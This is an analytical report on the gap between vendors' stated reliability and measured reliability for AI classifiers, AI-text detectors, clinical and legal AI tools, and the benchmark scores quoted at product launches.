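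In November, *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) found that Jev was also overconfident about whether search results were relevant. A correction fitted on one collection of searches removed much of the error and also worked on another. Customers can't count on corrections carrying over like this, though. Tang and Zheng report that in a study of Jev as a judge of other models' answers, corrections fitted on small samples worked unevenly even on new cases of the same kind.

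Some testers used questions with easily calculated probabilities. Islam cites a test on the software site GitHub in which Jev had to predict rolls of a fair die. In 400 trials, it chose face 1 every time and gave it an average probability of 82.9%. It was right 19% of the time, about what chance would give.

Part of the problem seems to be the type of question. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares Choice, yes/no and Score answers on the same items, all with known probabilities, and finds that Choice answers are the worst calibrated. Jev tended to give very high probabilities on Choice questions when the true probability was at least 50%. This may be compatible with the good results on the 37 datasets. Most sorting tasks have one right answer per item, so near-certain probabilities do little harm if the model is usually right, but they are badly wrong for a die or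 a coin.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each option may therefore help, but the answers may be inconsistent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this with three labels, exactly one of which applied, so Jev's three probabilities should have added up to 1. Their average total was 1.14. Jev was still more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation was off from 1 by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.122 or 0.293 for Qwen, depending on how the researchers obtained Qwen's probabilities. TypeSafe itself notes that separate answers need not add up.

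Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that TypeSafe couldn't keep its promise to every customer even in principle, because calibration depends on the customer's data as well as the model. For example, two companies may define spam the same way but receive different amounts of it, and Jev will give both the same probability for the same email.

For example, suppose half of one company's emails are spam, and Jev is perfectly calibrated there. Of the emails it scores at 80%, four are spam for every genuine one. At a second company, both spam and genuine emails look the same as they do at the first, but only one email in ten is spam. Genuine emails are nine times as common relative to spam as at the first company, so the odds that an email scored at 80% is spam fall from 4:1 to 4:9. Only 31% of the emails with that score are spam.

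Molas is right about this, but the argument applies to every general-purpose classifier, and the title goes too far because Jev can be well calibrated for a particular customer, as it was on some of the public datasets. Telling Jev what share of the customer's messages are spam may not fix the problem. Molas cites a case where the prompt made clear that a coin was fair and Jev still gave heads a probability of 92%.

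### Why one test found zeros and another didn't

Rafe and Das report that Jev never gave a probability of exactly zero in 2.4 million answers, but Islam reports that it gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of messages. Both studies tested version 1.13, so a version change probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The number of options probably explains the difference. The 2.4 million answers all came from yes/no questions, 16 for each of 150,000 crash reports, and the lowest probability Jev gave was 0.01. Islam's question had 77 options. If every option had to get at least 0.01, the 76 losing options would total at least 0.76, and the winner could get at most 0.24. That would be hard to reconcile with an average confidence of 88.1%. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, so with this many options, most of the losing ones have to round to zero.

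When Jev gives the right category a zero, lowering the threshold or looking at its second choice won't recover that category. These cases made up about 30% of Jev's errors on the banking messages. On yes/no questions, the minimum of 0.01 is too high for rare events. Only about 0.2% of the crash reports mentioned a pregnancy, so even Jev's lowest answer was five times the average chance.

### Accuracy against other models

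Ibrahim and Zaki registered their main comparisons in advance, which makes their study one of the stronger early ones. They had Jev and 19 language models label the same texts for features such as humour, politeness and political ideology. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks. The median gap was 11.6 points of macro-F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases and gives every category equal weight.

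The comparison somewhat disadvantages Jev, because the researchers picked the best of the 19 models separately for each task after seeing the scores. Jev had a higher median score than five of the language models. On political text, it scored about 2 points below the best model at classifying passages from ideological books, which is within the margin of error, but about 17 points below on longer media texts. Jev did best on features of Indian English, where it scored 4 points above the best language model, though that lead could be due to chance.

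On the Texas crash reports, Jev's F1 score was 0.908. One of the two frontier models that Rafe and Das tested scored 0.059 higher, and the other's score was indistinguishable from Jev's. Some of Jev's results were poor despite its overall score. When it recorded that someone wasn't wearing a seat belt, the crash report stated this only 29% of the time.

Tang and Zheng summarise a study by Huang and colleagues that used Jev to judge the accuracy of radiology reports. Jev nearly matched RadMatch, a tool that runs locally, on one measure of agreement with the reference scores (0.573 against 0.580). On a set of 200 pairs of reports, Jev scored well below RadMatch (0.322 against 0.453).

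Jev did better against smaller models. In the study of 37 datasets, it beat Qwen3.8-27B on 27 and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B on all 37. It also reached 95% to 99% accuracy on four well-known tests, including one that involves sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

Such easy tests can make models look equal when they aren't. Tang and Zheng cite a paper in which Jev and several language models all got 100 out of 100 answers right on scientific choices. Those 100 answers came from only 20 different questions. On JudgeBench, a harder test of judging other models' answers, Jev scored 14.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

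The early papers also don't show that the fixed list itself improves accuracy. To test that, researchers need to compare the results with an ordinary language model's probabilities for the same options, preferably using the same underlying model. Only five of the 27 papers clearly did so, and Tang and Zheng found that none of those five showed an independent advantage for the new interface. A fixed list makes answers easier for software to use, but a customer can get much of that benefit from an ordinary model.

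### Where the savings held and where they disappeared

Almeida's post gives response times of 0.07 to 0.5 seconds for Jev, against 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models. The early papers that report response times support the figures for Jev. According to Tang and Zheng, the median for single requests, where given, is usually between about 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, though seven of the papers that tested a model give no response times. The size of Jev's advantage depends on the model it is compared with. In Jevals' support-ticket example, Jev took 0.45 seconds and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster models, took 1.38, so Jev was about three times as fast. Islam cites much larger figures from TypeSafe's own workflow tests, in which Jev was 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper.

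Jev is cheap. Labelling all 7,977 texts in Ibrahim and Zaki's study cost $0.21 with Jev and $62.99 with Claude Fable 5.1. On the median task, the best language model cost 44 times as much as Jev. But Gemma 4 31B, an open model, cost only about twice as much as Jev and had a higher median score. A customer choosing between cheap models would therefore save far less by picking Jev, and might lose accuracy.

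Customers also can't work out what they will pay from the price per token alone, because they pay for the questions as well as the text. A typical crash report came to about 89 tokens, while Rafe and Das's 27 questions and their instructions came to about 3,451. Even so, Rafe and Das estimate that coding all 5 million reports would cost only $774.

Jev's speed or cost advantage disappeared in some systems. Tang and Zheng describe a study of network management in which Jev was faster than a language model until the system began storing answers to repeated requests. The median difference then fell below a millisecond. The same research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than a DeepSeek model on one workload and 1.7 times as expensive per call on another. In a third case, an AI agent that used Jev first and a stronger model for hard decisions cost $0.057, while one that used a cheap language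 model first cost $0.041. Their accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Is a wrong answer with low confidence a hallucination?

Almeida's post lists hallucinations, chat responses and code as things that generated text can contain. If only text can be a hallucination, a model that writes no text can't hallucinate. That is a real benefit, since Jev can't invent a court case or a medical study. But under this definition, a customer can't learn from the claim how often Jev chooses the wrong option.

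A better defence of the claim is that Jev attaches a probability to every answer, whereas a hallucination, in the usual sense, is presented as if it were correct. If Jev chooses the wrong team for a support ticket but gives that team a probability of only 40%, the user can see that the answer may well be wrong, so it seems fair not to call the error a hallucination. This defence works only if Jev's wrong answers usually have low probabilities, so the answers to check are those with the highest probabilities.

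| Test | Stated confidence | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Banking messages (Islam) | 100% | 2.5% |
| Figurative language (Ibrahim and Zaki) | 90% or more | 2.5% |
| Median social science task (Ibrahim and Zaki) | 90% or more | 18.5% |
| Relevance of search results (Lin) | above 90% | 34% |
| Empathy in peer support (Ibrahim and Zaki) | 90% or more | 62% |

A calibrated model should be wrong in at most 10% of the answers it gives with at least 90% confidence. Jev meets this standard easily on figurative language and fails it on the median social science task. On empathy, it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the texts, and nearly half of all its answers on that task were wrong despite having that level of confidence. Every language model also did badly on this task, but a warning would be most useful on a hard task. By the usual definition, these confident errors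 are hallucinations, even though each one is a valid option from the list.

The defence also depends on what the customer does with the probability. Software that just takes the top option ignores the warning a low probability gives, while customers who use the probability can benefit a lot. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label if its confidence was at least 80% and sent the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, against 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. Islam estimates that a bank aiming for 95% precision could let Jev handle nearly 60% of messages without a person reading them. But on the empathy task, raising the threshold to 90% would have been little help, because Jev's confident answers were right 38.3% of the time, barely more than the 37.1% that Ibrahim and Zaki give as the task's base rate.

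## How far has measured reliability fallen short of what vendors stated?

TypeSafe launched Jev without publishing how often its answers are right. Other vendors have advertised exact figures, which were sometimes far higher than outside evidence supported. The size of the gap depends on which cases and errors each side counted.

### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its website claimed the tool could do this "with 98.3% accuracy" for text from ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. From September 2023, customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use.

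*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the model behind its tool. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's website, however, said it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

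The students had tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and had published the results. According to the complaint, Workado based its 98.3% on the academic results, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

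The FTC's press release calls the 53% an "accuracy rate", while the complaint correctly treats it as a detection rate. Both documents compare the tool to a coin toss, which is probably too harsh. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified 95.8% of the human texts, because the average of 95.8% and 53.2% is 74.5%. A coin toss would identify half. The model missed nearly half of the AI-written texts, but on these assumptions it rarely labelled human texts as AI-written.

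Accuracy of 74.5% is still far below 98.3%. Workado accepted a consent order, so no court tested the FTC's allegations. If the allegations are true, 98.3% was a real result, but for a kind of text that few of Workado's customers wrote.

### Why a 98% accurate detector can be wrong in half its alarms

Even if the 98% had been true for every kind of text, it could have misled a teacher or an editor. Suppose a detector catches 98% of AI-written texts and clears 98% of human-written ones (its specificity). A university uses it to check 10,000 essays, 2% of which are AI-written.

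The detector catches 196 of the 200 AI-written essays, but it also wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 human-written ones (2%). So half of the students it flags are innocent, even though it classifies 98% of all essays correctly.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, s is the specificity, and p is the share of texts that are AI-written. The table also applies it to the figures estimated above for Workado's model.

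| Share of texts that are AI-written | Wrong alarms, 98% detector | Wrong alarms, Workado's model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 42% |
| 2% | 50% | 79% |

Developers often test detectors on equal numbers of human and AI texts, as in the top row. The bottom row is more relevant to a buyer who expects few AI-written texts. The detector is the same in every row, so a vendor can't state how often the detector's alarms are right without assuming what share of the customer's texts are AI-written.

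### A detector that did well in an outside test

Pangram Labs also sells a detector of AI-written text, and has advertised that the detector wrongly flags only about one in 10,000 human-written texts. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested it in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), along with two commercial rivals, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, the language model the Norwegian students had also used.

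Jabarian and Imas collected nearly 2,000 human-written passages, including news articles, product reviews and CVs, and had several language models write counterparts. They measured how often four detectors raised false alarms on the human writing and how often they missed the AI texts. Pangram's rates of both errors were close to zero, and they stayed low on very short passages and on texts altered by a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI writing. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing many more AI texts.

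This is good evidence that Pangram's detector works well, and it comes from a test on many sorts of everyday text, which Workado never ran. But 2,000 human passages are too few to confirm a false alarm rate as low as one in 10,000. At a rate of 0.5%, the detector would wrongly flag 49 students at the university in the example, and about one alarm in five would be wrong, compared with about one student wrongly flagged at a rate of one in 10,000. The results apply to the language models of 2025, so a buyer would want a newer test that includes current ones.

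### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals face the same problem with rare conditions. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, gave its customers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83; random guessing would get 0.5.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, which is a test by people other than the maker on data the maker did not choose. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of only 0.63. At an alarm threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those alarms were correct, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

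Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it said customers should do before using it. Choosing a better threshold, one kind of tuning, might have improved the balance between false alarms and missed cases. But it could not have closed the gap between the AUCs of 0.63 and 0.76, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on Michigan's own patients might have closed the gap.

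Part of the gap probably came from differences in how each side decided which patients had sepsis and when it began. The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A model that does this can look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors have already started treatment, when a warning is of little use.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

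In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, published a test of the original version that accounted for the timing of its predictions. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about chance level when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. These results explain much of what went wrong with the original version, but they don't show how well the current one works.

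### Pieces and the one in 100,000

Epic reported a standard measure that outsiders could calculate for themselves, but Pieces Technologies used its own measures. Pieces is a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These two limits are the same, although the labels sound like different grades of error.

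Both figures are reported without a unit, so each could be the share of summaries, sentences or individual facts that contain a severe error. If a typical summary contains 30 facts, one error in 100,000 facts would mean about one in 3,300 summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The advertised limit would allow about 54 severe hallucinations among them if it applied to summaries, and about 1,600 if it applied to facts.

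In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major hospitals in Texas used the software. But Paxton's announcement included no measured rate to compare with the advertised one, and his office didn't answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated. So outsiders can't tell whether the actual rate differed from the advertised one, or by how much.

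Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate, and signed an agreement with Texas that carried no financial penalty. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Pieces objected to the announcement, saying that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. Pieces also said that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations in clinical summaries by severity, so it had spent several years building one. That is a good reason for a company to write its own definition, but readers then need that definition to interpret the rate.

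A Pieces spokesperson outlined the method to Healthcare Dive. The company's system selects summaries at random, and a second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any errors.

Random selection is a strength because it prevents the company from checking only easy cases. The second AI is the weak point, because if physicians read only what it flags, the errors it misses are never counted. For example, if it finds a quarter of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is four times the measured one. Pieces could estimate how many errors the second AI misses by having physicians also read a random sample of unflagged summaries, but the public description doesn't include this step. Supporting a rate as low as one in 100,000 also takes a very large sample.

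### What "hallucination-free" legal citations meant

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. From late 2023, both sold chatbots that answer legal questions using retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

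In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these tools in the spring of 2024, along with Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own legal guides. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

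The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another marker, who had not seen the first marks, rescored 48 answers and gave 85% of them the same mark.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
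|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column follows from the others. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often per question than Lexis+ AI, but only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, so the vendors were right that RAG helps.

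Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been that long and its risk of error per word had stayed the same, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. Length can therefore explain part of the difference between its 17% and Westlaw's 33%, but probably not all of it.

Some of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to notice. Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it gave them a real case by a different judge.

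That last citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense LexisNexis intended. In its reply to the study, LexisNexis said its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can open the reference by hyperlink. He also said the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the study found.

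The claim seems to have been nearly true on this narrow reading. Magesh and colleagues accept that the tool linked to real documents, though they mention a report that it had cited cases from a year that hadn't yet begun. They point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. Few lawyers would take "hallucination-free" to mean only that the link works. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a case in which a party told a court it had relied on LexisNexis's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the party's lawyer $3,500.

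### The dispute with Thomson Reuters

The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. LawNext (2024) fairly criticised the study for still quoting the "nearly zero" remark, which referred to the untested product. Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access after they were criticised for the omission, and LawNext (2024) reported in June that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

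Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the product was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He also noted that the product's home page had carried a warning about occasional inaccuracies since launch, and conceded that the product could be more explicit about its limitations.

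Dahn may be right about the questions, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and don't present their results as an estimate of how often the tools fail in everyday use. But the choice of questions can't easily explain the whole difference between 90% and 42%, because hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, the main use of such tools. The two sides may also have graded answers differently. The study counts a correct answer without a citation as incomplete, and Dahn's reply doesn't define accuracy. Thomson Reuters could have settled much of this by publishing its questions and grades.

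### Where the legal tools stand now

The 2024 figures no longer describe the products a law firm can buy. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the researchers tested the first. LLRX argues that legal AI tools are now much better and that using the study against today's products is foolish. LLRX also found that vendors had toned down their promises. For example, LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post about its citations from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy", though the web address still contains the old wording.

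The most encouraging newer test is *VLAIR*, Vals AI's October 2025 report on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI put the questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

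When they gave an answer, the legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80%. All four were more accurate than the lawyers. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their marks for completeness. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which supports their makers' argument that a specialised database is worth paying for. But scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

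These results don't cover the two largest vendors. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* says that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that Lexis+ AI had also withdrawn from the sections published in Vals AI's first report, which covered other legal tasks. Vendors that do badly have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores are probably better than the market's as a whole.

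*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) independently tested newer LexisNexis and Westlaw features that compare the laws of all 50 states, and its results were much less favourable. LexisNexis had advertised that its tool could do in minutes what used to take weeks. The researchers asked 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. They took the correct answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

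Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, whereas LexisNexis's found only 29% of the laws, and 31% of its "yes" answers were wrong. LexisNexis's tool also changed half of its answers to 24 test questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

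The comparison has some weaknesses. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, a rival tool that scored 83%. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so it received much less context than the others. The Department of Labor's survey also contained mistakes. The researchers corrected STARA's score for these, which raised it to 92%, but didn't fully recheck the commercial tools. In a partial check of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct. If the same share held for all 596, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by about 4 points, to 62%. That would leave most of the gap with STARA, and it wouldn't account for the shorter questions Westlaw received.

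*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, finds that studies appear slowly while the products change fast, and that each study covers particular tools and tasks. There appears to be no public outside test of the current general research chatbots from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These chatbots are probably better than the 2024 versions, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

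Court records show that serious errors still occur. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the brief cited real legal authorities. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted to copying claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Such cases can't show how often the tools fail, because nobody counts the briefs without errors.

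Demir also tested how language models behave when the right authority is missing. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five listed holdings, or legal conclusions, the passage was citing. In 1,670 questions, Demir removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev did so in 30%, but it also wrongly answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that included the correct holding. Each language model made that mistake in less than 8%. Most of the language models were small and cheap, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. The test didn't include any commercial legal research product.

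A similar error is common in court filings. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support.

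## Why do benchmark scores quoted at launch often fail to predict reliability in use?

Thomson Reuters kept the questions behind its 90% figure private. Laboratories that build general-purpose models mostly quote public benchmarks, which have published rules and list rivals' scores. This makes their claims easier to check, but even a correct benchmark score can be a poor guide to how reliably a model will do a customer's work.

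### Publishing the best of many variants

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

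Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will probably be too high, because the winner is the luckiest. The typical size of the luck in a score is its standard error. For a model with a true accuracy of 80% on a 200-question test, this is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

An LMArena rating based on 1,000 votes between well-matched models has a standard error of about 11 points. The table gives the average result of picking the highest-scoring of several equally good variants.

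| Variants tested | Lead of the best, in standard errors | Best score on the 200-question test | Luck in the best LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.6% | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83.3% | 13 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.4% | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 85.7% | 22 points |

These figures assume that chance affects each variant's score independently. Variants of one model that answer the same 200 questions tend to fail on the same ones, so the gain would usually be smaller for them.

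*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a much larger figure. In its simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best rating by about 100 points. Luck alone would produce that gain only if each rating were based on about 30 votes, so most of the simulated gain probably comes from real differences between the variants. LMArena called the simulation flawed, and it seems partly right on this point. If a company tests ten different versions, sells the best one and quotes a rating from fresh votes, it hasn't misled anyone. But the paper also reports large gains from even a few private variants in experiments on the real site, and says companies can gain an advantage by submitting identical models.

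LMArena also replied that a company that submits fewer variants than its rivals isn't being treated unfairly. That may be true, but it doesn't help buyers much. If every company picked the best of 27 scores, the ranking might be fair, but all the scores would still be too high.

A launch score is less useful to a buyer if the variant that earned it isn't the one on sale. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it quoted an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Developers could download only a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was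 customised to appeal to voters, and updated its policies.

Vendors can also choose which benchmarks to emphasize. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the charts in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 as "somewhat selected" to make its models look cheap for their ability. OpenAI published the other results in the same post, so readers could check them.

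### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in a November 2026 announcement quoted by Mowshowitz that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another.

ARC Prize explained the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September, when it tested the previous model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit in the model's context window.

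GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter also made scores depend less on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before acting. Across six effort levels, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 on the standard setup.

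The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher of two ARC-AGI-3 scores, saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the omission and noted that ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. Turning on the two features tripled the score. With them on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Customers can turn on the same features, so a test without them understates what those customers can get.

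The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when run with Strands' own software, compared with 30.16% on the standard setup. Strands has an interest in the result, but the size of the gap makes The Next Web's headline look one-sided, since a score always depends on both the model and the setup.

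The standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies because they all face the same conditions. Comparing one vendor's adapter score with another's standard score would be a mistake. The adapter figure is better for estimating how GPT-6.2 Astra will perform for a customer who runs it as OpenAI intends. A company that uses the model through other software, which may discard the reasoning after every request, could get results closer to the lower figure.

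Neither figure is strong evidence of how well a model does office work. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Leaked answers and broken questions

AI laboratories often quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, at launch. In each task, a model receives a problem report from a real open-source project and has to fix the code. Tests that the model can't see then check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experienced programmers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks for faults, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

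One reason is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The coding tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public, and laboratories train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID, and its answer included the line numbers. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

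The other reason was that many tasks were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so the test rejected many correct fixes.

The benchmark had 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass them without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left better models little room to score higher. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned the software version that introduced a required but unstated parameter.

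OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made by Scale AI. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

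Faulty tasks can lower or raise scores, because an overly strict test fails correct work and one that checks too little passes incomplete work. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must have been broken.

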